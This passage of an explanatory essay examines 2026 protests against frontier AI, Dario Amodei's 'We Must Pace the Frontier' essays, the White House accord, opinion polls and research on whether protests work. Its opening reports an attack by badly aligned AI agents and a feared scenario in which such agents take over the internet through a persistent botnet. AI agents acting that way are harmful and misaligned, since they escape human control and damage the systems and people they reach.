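In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for changing his position: AI was speeding up the development of its own successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a large group of badly aligned agents could do. He feared that within six to twelve months such a group could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

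He proposed three steps:

1. Companies would let independent evaluators work inside them with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of development, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, and would take seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

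*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, recommends a legal speed limit to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement. This is much closer to the protesters' position than anything Amodei had supported in January, when he told an audience in Davos that competition with China made it very hard to slow down. But he calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He also writes that the idea of a pause "made little sense" in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones.

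Amodei's explanation of his own motives isn't conclusive. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and he had little reason to tell investors that people outside his office had persuaded him. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* lists other possible influences on the essay and its reception. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had drawn wide attention to the risk of extinction, and Anthropic and OpenAI were far enough ahead of Chinese companies to accept some delay. Cynics read the essay as marketing for the share sale.

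The Dreamforce rally cannot have prompted the essay, because it took place five days after the essay appeared. OpenAI also appears to have been moving the same way already. Altman replied that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI "in recent weeks", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, which would put those discussions in the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack.

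Trump at first rejected any slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", but on 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Amodei says it recommends steps similar to his own proposal for evaluators, so it more likely came from the companies than from the protesters.

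Stop the AI Race had also wanted independent auditors, but to check that every company had paused. The accord provides for auditors but not a pause. It may still help the campaign, since auditors who already know how a company trains its models could check a pause more quickly if governments ever agreed on one. It could also make a pause less likely by letting politicians say they have dealt with the problem.

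Protesters can more plausibly claim credit for some smaller changes. Google DeepMind did not say who had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro until PauseAI UK had protested and politicians had signed its letter. Public anger probably helped to change OpenAI's Pentagon contract, though it is uncertain how much QuitGPT contributed. Residents have clearly stopped some data centres. Demis Hassabis expressed support for a collective pause two weeks after Trazzi's film, but nobody has shown that he had seen it.

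Amodei describes one way outside pressure can work without anyone acknowledging it. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in those practices. He thinks customers and the media sometimes have the same effect. If he is right, a protest that leads a few good researchers to refuse a job could matter more than its size suggests. The campaigns haven't published a count of such refusals.

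### What the polls measure

Polls regularly find that most people want AI companies to slow down or meet strict conditions. The protests did not create this majority. Polls had found a majority for slower development in 2023, before Stop AI existed. Three polls from 2025 asked about related ideas in different ways:

| Sponsor | Sample | What people supported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, through YouGov | 2,344 British adults, January 2025 | Outlawing the development of AI smarter than humans | 60% |
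| Special Competitive Studies Project, with Gallup | 3,128 US adults, April–May 2025 | Keeping rules on AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly | 80% |
| Future of Life Institute | About 2,000 US adults, autumn 2025 | No superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable | 64% |

Two of the sponsors campaign for strict limits on AI, but the Special Competitive Studies Project does not. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, founded the think tank to help the United States compete in technology, so its result is useful support for the view that the public cares more about safety than speed. Only 9% of respondents chose the opposite option, to develop AI as fast as possible even with fewer safety rules. But the question was about rules that might slow AI down as a side effect, and someone could support such rules and still oppose a pause.

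The Future of Life Institute's wording is easy to agree with because it includes a condition most people would want for any dangerous technology. In the press release by Hardin, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", which went well beyond the poll's result. In the poll, 5% supported the current state of unregulated development. The other 95% would include people who had no opinion or wanted only light rules.

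Very few people who support a position in a poll go on to act on it. If 64% of American adults want to hold back superintelligence, that is about 170 million people. By the end of May 2026, about 1,000 had pledged to join Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's march in Washington, or about six for every million who agreed. Many of the others had probably never heard of the pledge. Marching might also require a day off work and a plane ticket for something that may not succeed, while a survey takes a minute to answer.

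People act when it is easy and the result affects them directly. In November 2026, for example, voters supported limits on data centres in almost every local ballot. Voting took little effort, and the data centres might have been built near their homes. Campaigns against frontier AI therefore have a reason to seek referendums or pledges from election candidates, which would require less effort from supporters than a march does.

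### Research on AI protests

*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 disputes between critics of AI systems and the companies or governments responsible for them. The researchers gathered 87 candidates from a public database of AI incidents, earlier research and news reports, and kept those in which identifiable people had made specific demands of an identifiable organisation. One researcher classified all the cases, and two others each checked half. They disagreed about 12, mostly because the first researcher had missed evidence, and resolved these together.

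Critics won quickly when the harm was obvious, it was clear who had caused it, and the organisation had an easy alternative. In 2020, for example, the British government cancelled exams and used an algorithm to set A-level grades. Students protested, and the government soon switched to teachers' assessments. Critics of a chatbot for people with eating disorders got it shut down within a year.

The 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause is the closest case to the protests against frontier AI. Pi and colleagues classify its outcome as minimal or unresolved, despite its famous signatories and enormous publicity. In their view, the letter faced resistance because the harm lay in the future, where people could still dispute it, and because it threatened the commercial direction of the entire industry. They suggest that campaigners in this position may do better to start by gathering evidence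 and winning procedural safeguards.

Employee protests do not always succeed either. After staff protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, Google let it end. Staff later protested against Project Nimbus, a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government, but Google kept it. The Nimbus contract did not allow the company to withdraw its services. Campaigners who hope that staff can force a pause could face the same obstacle if a company has promised computing power or new models to customers years in advance.

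The events of 2026 fit the study's explanation fairly well. The Hugging Face attack was a real harm with an obvious culprit, and a two-week pause hurt OpenAI's business much less than giving up frontier AI would have. No company agreed to a lasting halt. But it is easy to fit an explanation to events that have already happened. Pi and colleagues chose well-documented, mostly prominent cases, and looked for patterns after they knew the results. Their study can suggest what helps a campaign, but it can't be used to estimate the odds that a march or blockade will succeed.

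Researchers have found that organisations often delay or weaken changes after agreeing to them, and this applies to the White House accord. In Idaho, people with disabilities challenged an algorithm that had cut their care budgets, and in 2017 they won an order to replace it. The state had not fully replaced it by 2026. A voluntary accord gives companies even more room to delay than an order does, so campaigners who want the auditors to have real access will have to keep checking that they get it.

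### Whether disruptive protest helps the moderates

A movement's most disruptive wing can raise or lower support for its moderate wing, which sociologists call the "radical flank effect." Stop AI's blockades might make PauseAI look reasonable by comparison. They might also convince people that everyone who warns about AI is an extremist.

Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested whether radical groups make moderate ones more popular in two online experiments with 2,772 people, published in 2022. Participants read about a moderate group campaigning on animal rights or climate change, and some also read about a radical group in the same movement. The moderates were more popular when the radicals used extreme tactics, because they seemed less radical by contrast. Radical aims without radical tactics did not have this effect. If that holds for AI, Stop AI's blockades might make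 PauseAI more popular, but Stop AI's demand for a permanent ban would not do so by itself.

Disruption can still reduce support for the group that carries it out. In six earlier experiments, Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that people supported a movement less after reading about its members blocking traffic or damaging property. They called this the activist's dilemma, since the tactics that get the most attention also tend to put people off.

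Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25 motorway for several days in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. Overall support for Friends of the Earth rose from about 50% to 53%. The study had no comparison group of people who had missed the news, and a United Nations climate summit began the same week, so something other than the protest may explain part of the rise.

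These results may not carry over well to AI. Most British people already knew about climate change and many had heard of Friends of the Earth, whereas few people could say how Stop AI differs from PauseAI. The contrast works only if people can tell the groups apart, and similar names make that harder. Participants in an experiment read a clear description of two separate groups, which newspaper readers often don't get. After the attack on Altman's home, news reports connected the suspect with the chat servers of both groups, although neither had admitted him as a member.

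The best evidence that protests can change politics comes from much larger ones. Andreas Madestam and colleagues studied the Tea Party, a conservative American movement that held rallies across the country on 15 April 2009. They compared places where it rained that day with similar places where it stayed dry. Rain kept people away from the rallies but had no other obvious connection with politics, so the comparison works almost like an experiment. The dry places later cast more votes for Republicans, and their members of Congress voted more conservatively.

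Hundreds of thousands of people took part in the Tea Party rallies, and the following year their supporters could vote for candidates who agreed with them. About 150 people marched against superintelligence in San Francisco in November 2026. The Tea Party research gives PauseAI UK a good reason to try to build larger crowds, but it provides little evidence about what a crowd of 150 can achieve. Local organising may matter more than the crowd, since people who met at a Tea Party rally often went on to campaign together.

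### Are the protests manufactured?

Some critics doubt that the protests are a grassroots movement. Eastman (2026) made this argument in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, published on the conservative website Legal Insurrection after the Dreamforce rally. In the part that Welborn republished on HotAir, Eastman pointed to the marchers' "carefully curated message and custom t-shirts." She also grouped their warnings with what she called mass hysteria spread by left-wing activists and the media.

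Matching T-shirts and an agreed slogan are poor evidence that a rich sponsor was faking a popular movement. A few dozen printed shirts cost several hundred dollars, which a small group of friends could raise, and organisers who want to appear on television usually try to agree on a message. Only about two dozen people came, probably far fewer than such a sponsor would have wanted. The charge of left-wing hysteria also doesn't explain why Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck signed the Future of Life Institute's call to prohibit superintelligence.

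There is a case for examining the groups' funding, because one wealthy organisation can make support for a ban look more independent than it is. The Future of Life Institute is PauseAI's largest single funder. It also wrote the superintelligence statement and paid for the poll it published alongside. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the institute tokens worth more than $600 million on paper. In February 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in the United States.

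Trazzi raised money for his film about the London hunger strike through a public appeal, and the film's budget would be very small for a professional campaign. Pull the Plug is harder to assess because its donor from the AI industry is anonymous.

Protesters can be sincere even when others pay for their organisers, stages and advertisements. Unions and churches funded much of the American civil rights movement, and its marchers still wanted the vote. The people who took the greatest risks in the AI protests also had little to gain from a sponsor. Guido Reichstadter went without food for 30 days, and Wynd Kaufmyn went to jail at 69.

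The super PAC Leading the Future gets much of its money from people with large investments in AI, and some of its affiliates do not have to name their donors. If hidden or concentrated funding is a reason to distrust a campaign, it is at least as much a reason to distrust the industry's campaign as the protesters'.
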